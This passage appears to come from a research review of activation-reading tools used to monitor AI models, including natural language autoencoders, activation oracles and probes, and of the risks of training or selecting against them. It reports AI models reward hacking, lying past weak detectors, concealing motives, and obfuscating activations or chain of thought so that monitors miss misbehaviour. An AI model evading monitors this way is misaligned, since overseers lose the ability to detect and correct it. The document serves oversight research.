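Readings often contain false statements about the text the model was processing. When Opus 4.6 worked on the couplet, one reading included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another NLA reading described a passage on Korean history as mentioning a specific chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, but the passage was only about historical records of that kind.

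Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model extract the checkable claims from readings and compare them with the input text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the readings of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference varied too much to show whether any single claim was true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other methods. These rules come from testing claims about the input, which people can check, and may not carry over to claims about what the model was planning.

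Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training objective. A text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "cat" for every activation about dogs and "dog" for every activation about cats. The reconstructor would learn the swap, and the variance explained could be just as high even though every reading was false.

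Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their readings for hidden codes by paraphrasing them, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But the swap of cats and dogs would probably pass the same test, because "chat" would still lead the reconstructor to the activation for dogs. Such a complete swap is unlikely when both parts start from sensible summaries. The Korean chronicle may be a mild version of it, though, since a false title can still help the reconstructor find activations about the right dynasty.

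In some early runs, before the researchers introduced the preparatory training, the text turned to gibberish while the variance explained went up. Training had apparently produced a code that only the NLA's two parts could use. The later NLAs did not do this, but their writing still got worse as training went on, and the researchers think enough training would likely produce an unreadable code. A rising reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is improving.

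In September 2026, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, proposed a different reward. The usual one scores a text only by the single best guess it allows. Suppose that one text fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often. Another fits 0 three-quarters of the time, and −2 or 2 equally often otherwise. The best guess is 0 for both texts and the average squared error is 1 for both, so the usual reward can't tell them apart, although they give quite different information. Lek and colleagues' method, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a text. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it kept the gains in useful information and curbed the growth of invented content and bad writing. (In the Claude NLAs, false claims were common but did not become more common during training, so the growth may depend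 on the model or on how researchers measure it.)

### Readings that go beyond the activation

Unlike a linear probe, a verbalizer is a whole language model, so its description of an activation can include conclusions that the original model never computed.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well Qwen3-8B could identify attributes such as a writer's native language. The documents included English essays by people with one of nine native languages. The researchers asked about the attributes in 32 different ways, giving Qwen either the document or NLA readings of four to eight activations from it. With almost every wording, Qwen did better with the readings than with the document.

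The verbalizer had no access to the essays, so the useful information must have come from the activations. But the activations may have contained only clues, such as a habit of leaving out articles, and the verbalizer may have inferred the language from those clues. An alarm that had to identify the writer's native language would work equally well whether the model or the verbalizer inferred it. The statement "the model knew that the writer's first language was Korean" would be true only if the model had inferred it.

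Verbalizers may also miss things that simpler tools can find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't put some of its own information into words. A model with a backdoor, for example, might be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it in the activations. They are unsure whether an NLA would find such a trigger.

### The cost of each reading

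An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so the 50 readings per transcript in the test-awareness study come to about 25,000 tokens. For the million transcripts in the earlier example, that would be 25 billion tokens, compared with about 25 million for the 1,009 transcripts that the low-compute alarm flagged. Running the NLA on every token is impractical even for a single transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. The main stage for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

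Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Published results on NLAs support that caution, because readings can invent details and miss a suspicion that the model has just written down. A monitor with these faults can still be useful as a second layer if it catches cases that reviewers of the model's written text would miss.

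### Asking a reader questions

Other readers, called activation oracles, answer a question about an activation instead of describing it freely. Researchers train them on activations for which they already know the right answer, for instance because an earlier instruction determined it. The question format looks well suited to an alarm because a company could ask "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" about every case and count the answers, without a grader to interpret a long description.

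However, the answers depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into question-answering readers and found that simple rewording of the questions raised or lowered test scores by about 10%. In a test about why a model had held back on a task, "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" gave different results. A company that sets an alarm's threshold using one wording would have to reset it after changing the question.

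These readers also produce made-up answers that sound very confident. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one produced an irrelevant explanation about making a brand name memorable. Such answers are harder to recognise than made-up details in a free description, because the question suggests what a plausible answer would look like.

Suppose a reader answers yes to "Does the model think the user is Russian?" in 90% of the cases where this is true and 45% of those where it isn't. A yes is then only twice as likely when the claim is true. Suppose also that an NLA mentions Russian without prompting in 30% of the true cases and 1% of the others, which makes a mention 30 times as likely when the claim is true. The question catches three times as many true cases, but each unprompted mention is much stronger evidence. An investigator looking for a cause would probably prefer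 the NLA's description, while someone running an alarm might prefer the question, provided that a second check can filter out the many false positives.

The elaborate training of an NLA gives question-answering readers little advantage. A simpler method, which first trains a model to reproduce the words just before an activation, often did as well with less compute. In one test, though, some readers given a lot of this training tried to reproduce the preceding words instead of answering the question.

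### When the model changes

A company that updates its model needs to know whether an old NLA still works on the new version. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reused NLAs on lightly retrained versions of the original models. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. They also subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a word, and had the NLA describe the difference. This recovered the word for most of these models. Training the NLA further on such differences improved its results, including on models not used in that training.

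Those models had learned to keep a word out of their answers, which is different from learning to keep it out of a reading. The model with the invented Oxford study had also learned to conceal its motive from users, but its training did not penalise it for what an NLA could find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no test on a model trained against its reader. If developers rewarded a model for harmless-looking readings, a frozen verbalizer might fail the way the frozen probes did.

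One advantage of an NLA over a probe here is that it trains on unlabelled activations, so a company could retrain it after every update without finding any bad cases. The company would still need labelled cases to test whether the alarm built on the readings worked.

The variance explained could also serve as a warning sign without labels. It would reveal a large change in the activations but could easily miss a small, important one. If a concept accounted for 0.5% of the variation and disappeared from the readings, the score might fall only from 0.700 to 0.695.

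*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains the model under study so that people can verify explanations of its activations. It also corrects the reconstruction score for chance, because rebuilt activations tend to somewhat resemble even the wrong originals. If their similarity is 0.9 to the right activations and 0.6 to mismatched ones, the corrected score is (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75. The training is meant to make the model easier to read, not to hide anything, but it still favours models on which the tool's results look better. Checking whether the readings had become more accurate would therefore require a tool that played no part in the training.

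## Hidden pressure from repeated audits, and rules for keeping the two jobs apart

Keeping a tool out of training doesn't guarantee that its readings stay independent. Companies train many versions of a model, audit them, and release the one with the best results. The audit then helps determine which model people use, even if no training run rewarded a good score on it.

### Choosing the best of ten

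Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model and scores each with the same probe, where a lower score is better. Each version has a true level of badness, B, and the probe adds an error, E:

S = B + E

Let B and E be independent and follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The lowest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the winning version looks

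1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.2

units better than average. Because B and E vary equally, each contributes half of this. The winner really is about 1.1 units better than an average version, and the other 1.1 units are error in its favour.

Choosing by the probe was worthwhile, but the winning score is a poor estimate of how good the winner is. A second tool with unrelated errors would on average put the winner only 1.1 units ahead, because the company didn't choose it for its errors on that tool. (A single reading from the second tool also contains error, so the company would have to compare the tools over several such choices to see the difference clearly.)

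The share of the apparent improvement that is real equals

Var(B) / (Var(B) + Var(E)),

where Var is the standard deviation squared. This share falls quickly when the candidates are much alike. If the ten versions differ only in minor settings, so that B has a standard deviation of 0.2, the winner looks 1.6 units better than average but is only 0.06 units better.

The error in the winner's favour grows slowly as candidates are added. With 100 versions and the original spreads, it is about 1.8 units instead of 1.1. It grows faster when engineers build each round from the last winner. Suppose they make ten variants of the winner, choose the best of those, and continue until they have chosen five times. If the variants inherit their parent's errors and differ from it as much as the original versions differed from one another, the score improves by about 11 units and the model by about 5.4.

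If the company then uses the same probe as an alarm on the released model, the alarm will probably miss more bad behaviour than its earlier tests suggested, because the company has favoured versions whose bad behaviour the probe scores too low. For the same reason, an explanation based on the score would make the model look safer than it is.

### Reused test data

Part of the error E may come from luck in the choice of test cases. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much the effect of luck can grow when analysts keep consulting the same test data. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a randomly chosen label. They used half of the examples for training and set the other half aside for testing, as a holdout set. Since the numbers had nothing to do with the labels, no classifier could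 have a true accuracy above 50%.

A simulated analyst searched 10,000 meaningless numbers for ones that correlated with the label in the training set, and kept only those whose correlation the holdout set confirmed. About 500 passed both checks by luck. The analyst combined 500 of them into a classifier, which was right on over 63% of the holdout examples. Each number agreed only very slightly with the holdout labels, but the classifier added up all 500 agreements. This happened even though the analyst never fitted anything to the holdout set and used it only to confirm one number at a time. A team that tries many small changes to a model and keeps those that improve its audit score is doing much the same.

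Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that controls what analysts learn from the holdout set. When an analyst asks how accurate a classifier is, the algorithm calculates its accuracy on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two answers are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the sets agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering once the budget runs out. In the experiment, with a threshold of four percentage points, Thresholdout prevented the false result. It also let the analyst find a good classifier in data where 20 of the numbers were slightly informative.

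The budget limits only the number of disagreements, so an analyst who rarely overfits can safely ask a very large number of questions.

The same paper also explains why short answers use up test data more slowly. After k yes-or-no answers, a developer has seen one of at most 2ᵏ possible sequences. Suppose a test planned in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result. If the developer instead chooses the test after seeing ten pass-or-fail results, that chance grows by a factor of at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to about 0.1%. If the auditor had reported ten scores to three decimal places, about 10³⁰ sequences would be possible, and the argument would no longer guarantee anything, although the test might still be sound.

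This matters for a tool that both explains and raises alarms, because explanations of why a model failed an audit can vary far more than a pass-or-fail result. They therefore reveal far more, and each detail can guide the developer's next attempt. The more useful an audit's explanations are for repairing a model, the sooner the audit may stop being an independent check on the repairs.

These methods don't reduce the part of the error that comes from a blind spot in the tool. Thresholdout can accurately estimate the average score a probe would give a model on new cases, but if the probe can't detect a certain kind of harm, that estimate will be too low as a measure of harm. Fresh test cases won't reveal this unless someone labels them without relying on the probe.

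### Discarding models that fail

Selection can distort a tool's readings, but it may still be much safer than training on the tool. MacDermott (2025) argues this with an example in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. In it, only 10% of a company's training ideas produce an aligned model (roughly, one that pursues what its developers intend). A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass.

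If the company adds the test to the training objective, training will probably make that tiny change. Nearly all models will then pass, but still only about 10% will be aligned. If the company instead saves the test for the end, discards each model that fails and tries another idea, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models out of 1,000 would pass. A model that passes would then have a 50% chance of being aligned.

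MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking passers-by to translate a sentence. The first person to succeed probably speaks French. But if a poster announces the sentence in advance and offers a million pounds for translating it, people who don't speak French will look up the translation.

The ten-model example fits this argument, since the winner really was better than average. Selecting from a fixed group can favour a model with a lucky error, but it doesn't create models designed to have one. MacDermott acknowledges that most real searches use earlier results to choose what to try next, which makes them more like training, but still expects overfitting to be a much smaller problem.

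*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that neither approach is always better. One objection is the cost of repeating training until a model passes. In MacDermott's example, 18% of models pass, so a company would need 5.6 training runs on average to get one that does. At the reply's illustrative price of $10 billion per run, that comes to about $56 billion.

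The attempts also aren't independent, because the same people come up with all the ideas, which may share the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the company's ideas work and a 50% chance that none do, so the average is still 10%. If the company keeps trying until a model passes, that model is aligned 69% of the time in the first case and never in the second, or about 35% of the time overall. Each failure should make the company less confident in its remaining ideas, so a pass after many failures is weaker evidence of alignment than a pass on the first attempt.

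The reply's main objection is that training on a test might produce more aligned models to begin with. The odds that a passing model is aligned are

odds before the test × Pr(pass | aligned) / Pr(pass | misaligned).

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, or a 50% chance. Suppose training on the test makes every model pass, so the test becomes useless, but also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. A passing model then has a 60% chance of being aligned, and the company doesn't have to discard any models.

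That would be a better outcome on average, but the company couldn't confirm it with the test, because all its models would also pass if the share had stayed at 10%. This is a strong reason to keep another tool in reserve even when training on one looks beneficial. The reply recommends using good tests on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas work. A company learns more from each failure this way than by discarding the model and choosing the next idea at random, but it also uses up the test's independence faster, as in the five rounds of selection.

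### Whether to train on the tools at all

The best-known rule against training on interpretability tools comes from Mowshowitz (2025), and Byrnes (2026) quotes it with approval in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Mowshowitz says developers should train a model only on its output, not on the technique they use to analyse how it produced that output, because they need the technique to find out when the model is misbehaving. If they train on the technique, the model learns to obfuscate its thinking, and they lose sight of that thinking "in exactly the ways you most need to know". Byrnes also quotes Yudkowsky (2022), who argues that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

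Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues that this worry should not rule out research. All training optimises some stand-in for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason why developers may use a model's outputs for this but not its internals. Some goals may be easier to specify using internals, such as training a model not to behave well only when it knows someone is watching. Nanda is unsure whether using such methods on the most capable models would do more good than harm, and sees that as a reason to run experiments.

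Nanda also expects the danger to depend on what else the model could learn. Training generally takes the easiest route to a better result. If the only way to succeed at a task is to defeat the tool, the tool has to be very robust. If there is also an honest way to succeed, the tool only has to make cheating less attractive than honesty. Wong and colleagues' experiments on reward hacking fit this view, since easier problems made honest attempts more rewarding and cheating less common.

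In a comment on Nanda's essay, Schoen argues that training on internals should be treated differently from training on outputs. If developers train on outputs, they can still check the model's written reasoning, and if that becomes unreliable, they can check its activations. Once they have trained on the activations too, an absence of visible misbehaviour may just mean that the activations are obfuscated, and developers have no further level to check. Nanda replies that interpretability includes many techniques, which can fail separately. Linear probes might fail while nonlinear ones still work, or probes for one concept might fail while those for another still work.

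Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models but thinks a different design might avoid the problem, and uses compassion as an example. People can feel distress just because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must detect that belief and turn it into a reward signal. Byrnes argues that the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. The signal changes what a person wants but doesn't directly change the beliefs that the detector reads, so it creates no direct pressure to hide them. A language model, however, uses the same weights for both beliefs and desires.

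Even this design has a gap, which Byrnes acknowledged in a correction to the essay. If a system happens to find a form of deception that the detector misses, the reward will encourage the system to repeat it, though the reward would not directly push the system to invent one. Using a frozen copy of a language model to read the answers provides a similar separation, because the reward can't alter the copy's activations, but it leaves the same gap. No one yet knows whether beliefs and desires can be separated inside a language model, or how to do it.

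Others think the answer depends on how deep a structure the tool reads. A model can easily stop using a superficial feature that happens to accompany deception, but hiding something its reasoning depends on would be harder, because scrambling that would also make the model worse at its tasks. On this view, anyone who wants to train on a tool should first explain why disguising what the tool reads would be harder for the model than ceasing to misbehave. Nobody has such an explanation for an ordinary probe, and the models that ignored the toy probe's first number could have changed it without getting worse at their tasks.

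Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes controlling what a model learns from each training example. For instance, ordinary training on correct maths solutions written in the style of a pirate teaches both the maths and the style. Goodfire uses SAE features to split the resulting update into labelled parts, and wants to let developers keep the maths and reject the style. Blocking the pirate direction fails because the model then learns the style another way. Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid this, but the essay doesn't describe them.

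Developers can select only among the parts they understand, and a harmful lesson could be in a part with a misleading label or none at all. This is a serious problem if SAEs miss most of the true features, as three leading designs did in Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data.

### Evidence on the dispute

Several findings suggest that training on a tool doesn't always ruin it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay that tentatively favours some training of this kind, reviews two studies by FAR, an AI safety research organisation. In one, the training data rewarded deception that a lie detector had failed to catch. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies and the model learned by trial and error from its own answers, the model lied more than 85% of the time after training. When the detector caught more than about 80%, or a strong penalty kept the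 model close to an honest starting point, it lied less than 25% of the time. Learning from a fixed set of answers also led to honesty.

In FAR's other study, models learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into their code. Training against deception probes from other settings produced two kinds of obfuscation. Some models' activations changed so that the probes no longer flagged them, and other models wrote text that justified the cheating. When the penalties for being flagged and for drifting from the original model were strong enough, training produced honest models instead.

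The same essay summarises work by Kaufmann and colleagues on written reasoning, which suggests a way to predict the outcome. They divide the reward into a part that depends on the model's reasoning and a part that depends on its output. Training makes the reasoning less informative if the best output requires reasoning that the first part penalises. It does no damage if the two parts are unrelated, and it can help if they support each other. The parts conflict, for example, when training penalises signs of cheating but still rewards successful cheating. Nobody has established that this rule holds for activations, but it fits the results of the experiments with probes.

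The evidence on repeated refitting is mixed. Nanda expects that refitting a probe many times during training will eventually make a concept impossible to probe. The harmfulness experiments showed no sign of this, although frequent blocking did hide a feature from linear probes in Goodfire's small artificial network. One commenter expected reward-only training to damage more probes than training through a single probe would. That prediction looks weaker, because the original probes survived reward-only training much better in Goodfire's later experiments.

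So far, Mowshowitz's rule looks too broad for small models. But the experiments support the reason behind it, because the probe's own score looked excellent in the failed runs. Researchers discovered the failures only by checking behaviour or running other tools.

Schoen and Nanda also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Schoen fears that companies will adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation, and thinks companies should have to show that it doesn't. Nanda thinks others could easily run the experiments that reveal obfuscation. Those experiments might persuade companies less easily than similar ones did for written reasoning, because written reasoning is plainly useful and the value of most tools for reading internals is still in doubt. More results won't settle this disagreement unless people agree on what a company must demonstrate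 before it trains a frontier model this way.

### Holding a tool back

A held-out tool is one that a company uses in neither training nor model selection. Some critics want to reserve interpretability as a test set, a plan Goodfire traces to *The Urgency of Interpretability* by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In response, Goodfire suggests using one set of tools in training and another for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while an audit before release can be slow and thorough.

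The main drawback of reserving a tool for audits is that developers can't use what may be their best tool to improve the model. They also have to decide what to do with a model that fails. If they release it anyway, the audit was pointless. If they repair it and run the same audit again, they have started to select for models that pass. The first result is the most independent, so a company that expects several attempts would need several tools in reserve.

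*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists alternatives to penalising the behaviour that a monitor detects. Developers can fix the flaw in the task that made cheating possible, which removes the reward for cheating whether or not the monitor would have caught it. They can also describe the fault in general terms and train the model on a principle that rules it out. These responses still use information from the monitor, but they don't directly reward the model for a lower monitor score.

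*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a different way to separate the two jobs in time. Developers would train on interpretability tools only once, evaluate the version from before that training, and make it available alongside the new one. The paper argues that repeated rounds would work like natural selection, with each round removing the bad behaviours that the tools catch and leaving those they miss. But most people might use the new version, and evaluating the old one can't show whether the final training introduced a fault.

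### Refitting, and using the score only as a reward

Refitting a probe can repair an alarm, but only for the kinds of harm that the new labels cover, and those labels take a lot of work to collect when bad cases are rare. Refitting once on the finished model puts no further pressure on it. But if a company refits during training and keeps penalising the score, it pushes the model away from each new probe in turn. It should therefore test the final model with a probe whose labels and design played no part in the training.

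Using the probe only in the reward does less damage to it. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, the company has to run that copy on every answer the model writes during training, which takes extra computation. People disagree about how hard this would be to set up at a large company. Nanda expected considerable trouble because training systems are complicated and mistakes are expensive, while a commenter estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days of work. Goodfire reports that a reward probe on a frozen copy reduced hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and kept working through billions of tokens of training.

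The weak point is the gap Byrnes describes. If the frozen copy misclassifies some kind of harmful answer as safe, it will keep doing so throughout training.

### Why unlike tools can fail together

Using several tools helps only if they tend to miss different cases. Suppose a probe and an alarm based on an NLA each miss 10% of bad cases. If their errors are independent, both miss the same case only 1% of the time. Now suppose that 8% of bad cases leave no trace in the activations at the layer both tools read. Both tools miss all of these, and each independently misses about 2% of the rest. Together they still miss slightly over 8%, compared with 10% for either tool alone.

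An NLA is more sophisticated than a linear probe, but it can't recover information that training has erased from the activations. To detect cases where this has happened, one of the tools would have to read another layer or the text itself.

Even when the activations still contain the information, tools can share blind spots because they were trained on the same labels or rely on the same assumption about how the model represents concepts. Goodfire points out that SAEs and similar methods all rely on one such assumption, which limits how much the tools used for training can differ from those used for testing. It is more optimistic about testing with tools such as activation oracles, because they can interpret more complicated patterns. They would help if training had changed the form of a concept, but not if it had erased the concept from the activations.

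A company can measure this overlap, much as Aether Research did, by training a model against one tool and checking how many of the remaining bad cases each of the other tools misses. It would have to repeat the test for each set of tools it relies on.

Developers can also combine different tools in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an Anthropic experiment in which two monitors that examined different parts of a model's work were harder to defeat together than separately. But developers who use all their tools in training have none left for an independent check.

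### Rationing a tool and confirming its findings

The theory of reused test data suggests limiting how often developers consult a tool and how much they learn each time. A separate team could keep the tool and tell developers only whether each model passed. Developers then wouldn't find out what went wrong, which they need to know to repair a model. To address this, the company could use one tool for detailed diagnosis and limit its use of a second tool for the final decision.

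A limit on the number of audits is easy to enforce, but that number is only a rough measure of the pressure they create. Ten checks of successive repairs to one model can reveal much more about how to pass the next check than ten checks of unrelated models. A limit also doesn't fix a blind spot the tool had from the start.

A company can confirm an explanation by another method before acting on it, as Anthropic's researchers did when they searched the training data for the cause of the language switches. This takes skilled work, so a company can do it for a few important findings but not for every flag.

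Companies also tend to check a tool's work only when it has found something, so they don't catch the faults it misses. To estimate how many it misses, a company has to examine some unflagged cases too. If it checks 1,000 of these at random and finds no faults, it can be 95% confident that the rate of missed faults is below about 0.3%. Over a million transcripts, that would still allow for nearly 3,000 missed faults.

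### What laboratories say they do

Public statements about keeping training and inspection apart mostly concern a model's written reasoning. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that developers, all else equal, avoid training this reasoning to "look nice". It also asked them to publish tests of how well people can monitor it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety testing, says the company experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features in its alignment assessment. An attribution graph traces how features inside a model influence one another and the output. All three methods depend on the model's activations, so they could share some blind spots. Nanda regards such uses in system cards as experimental and doesn't think companies' safety conclusions depend on them. Goodfire says its own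 ideas for keeping training and testing separate are still hypothetical and need extensive testing before anyone uses them in a frontier training run.

Companies have also found it hard to follow simpler rules. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several cases in which Anthropic's training signals had access to a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). One technical error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed the reasoning in a smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes. With Opus 4, the cause seems to have been unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training.

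Even keeping the signals perfectly separate might not be enough. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that training on outputs alone can affect reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, because each answer depends on the reasoning before it, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning. The paper proposes a remedy for each. A held-out probe could lose its independence in similar ways, since training on outputs also changes the activations it reads.

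OpenAI accidentally graded written reasoning as well. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The review describes a hypothetical case in which the model mentioned misaligned goals in one in a thousand of those attempts, or 15 in every million training attempts, and received a lower reward each time. The model could then learn to stop mentioning such goals while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.
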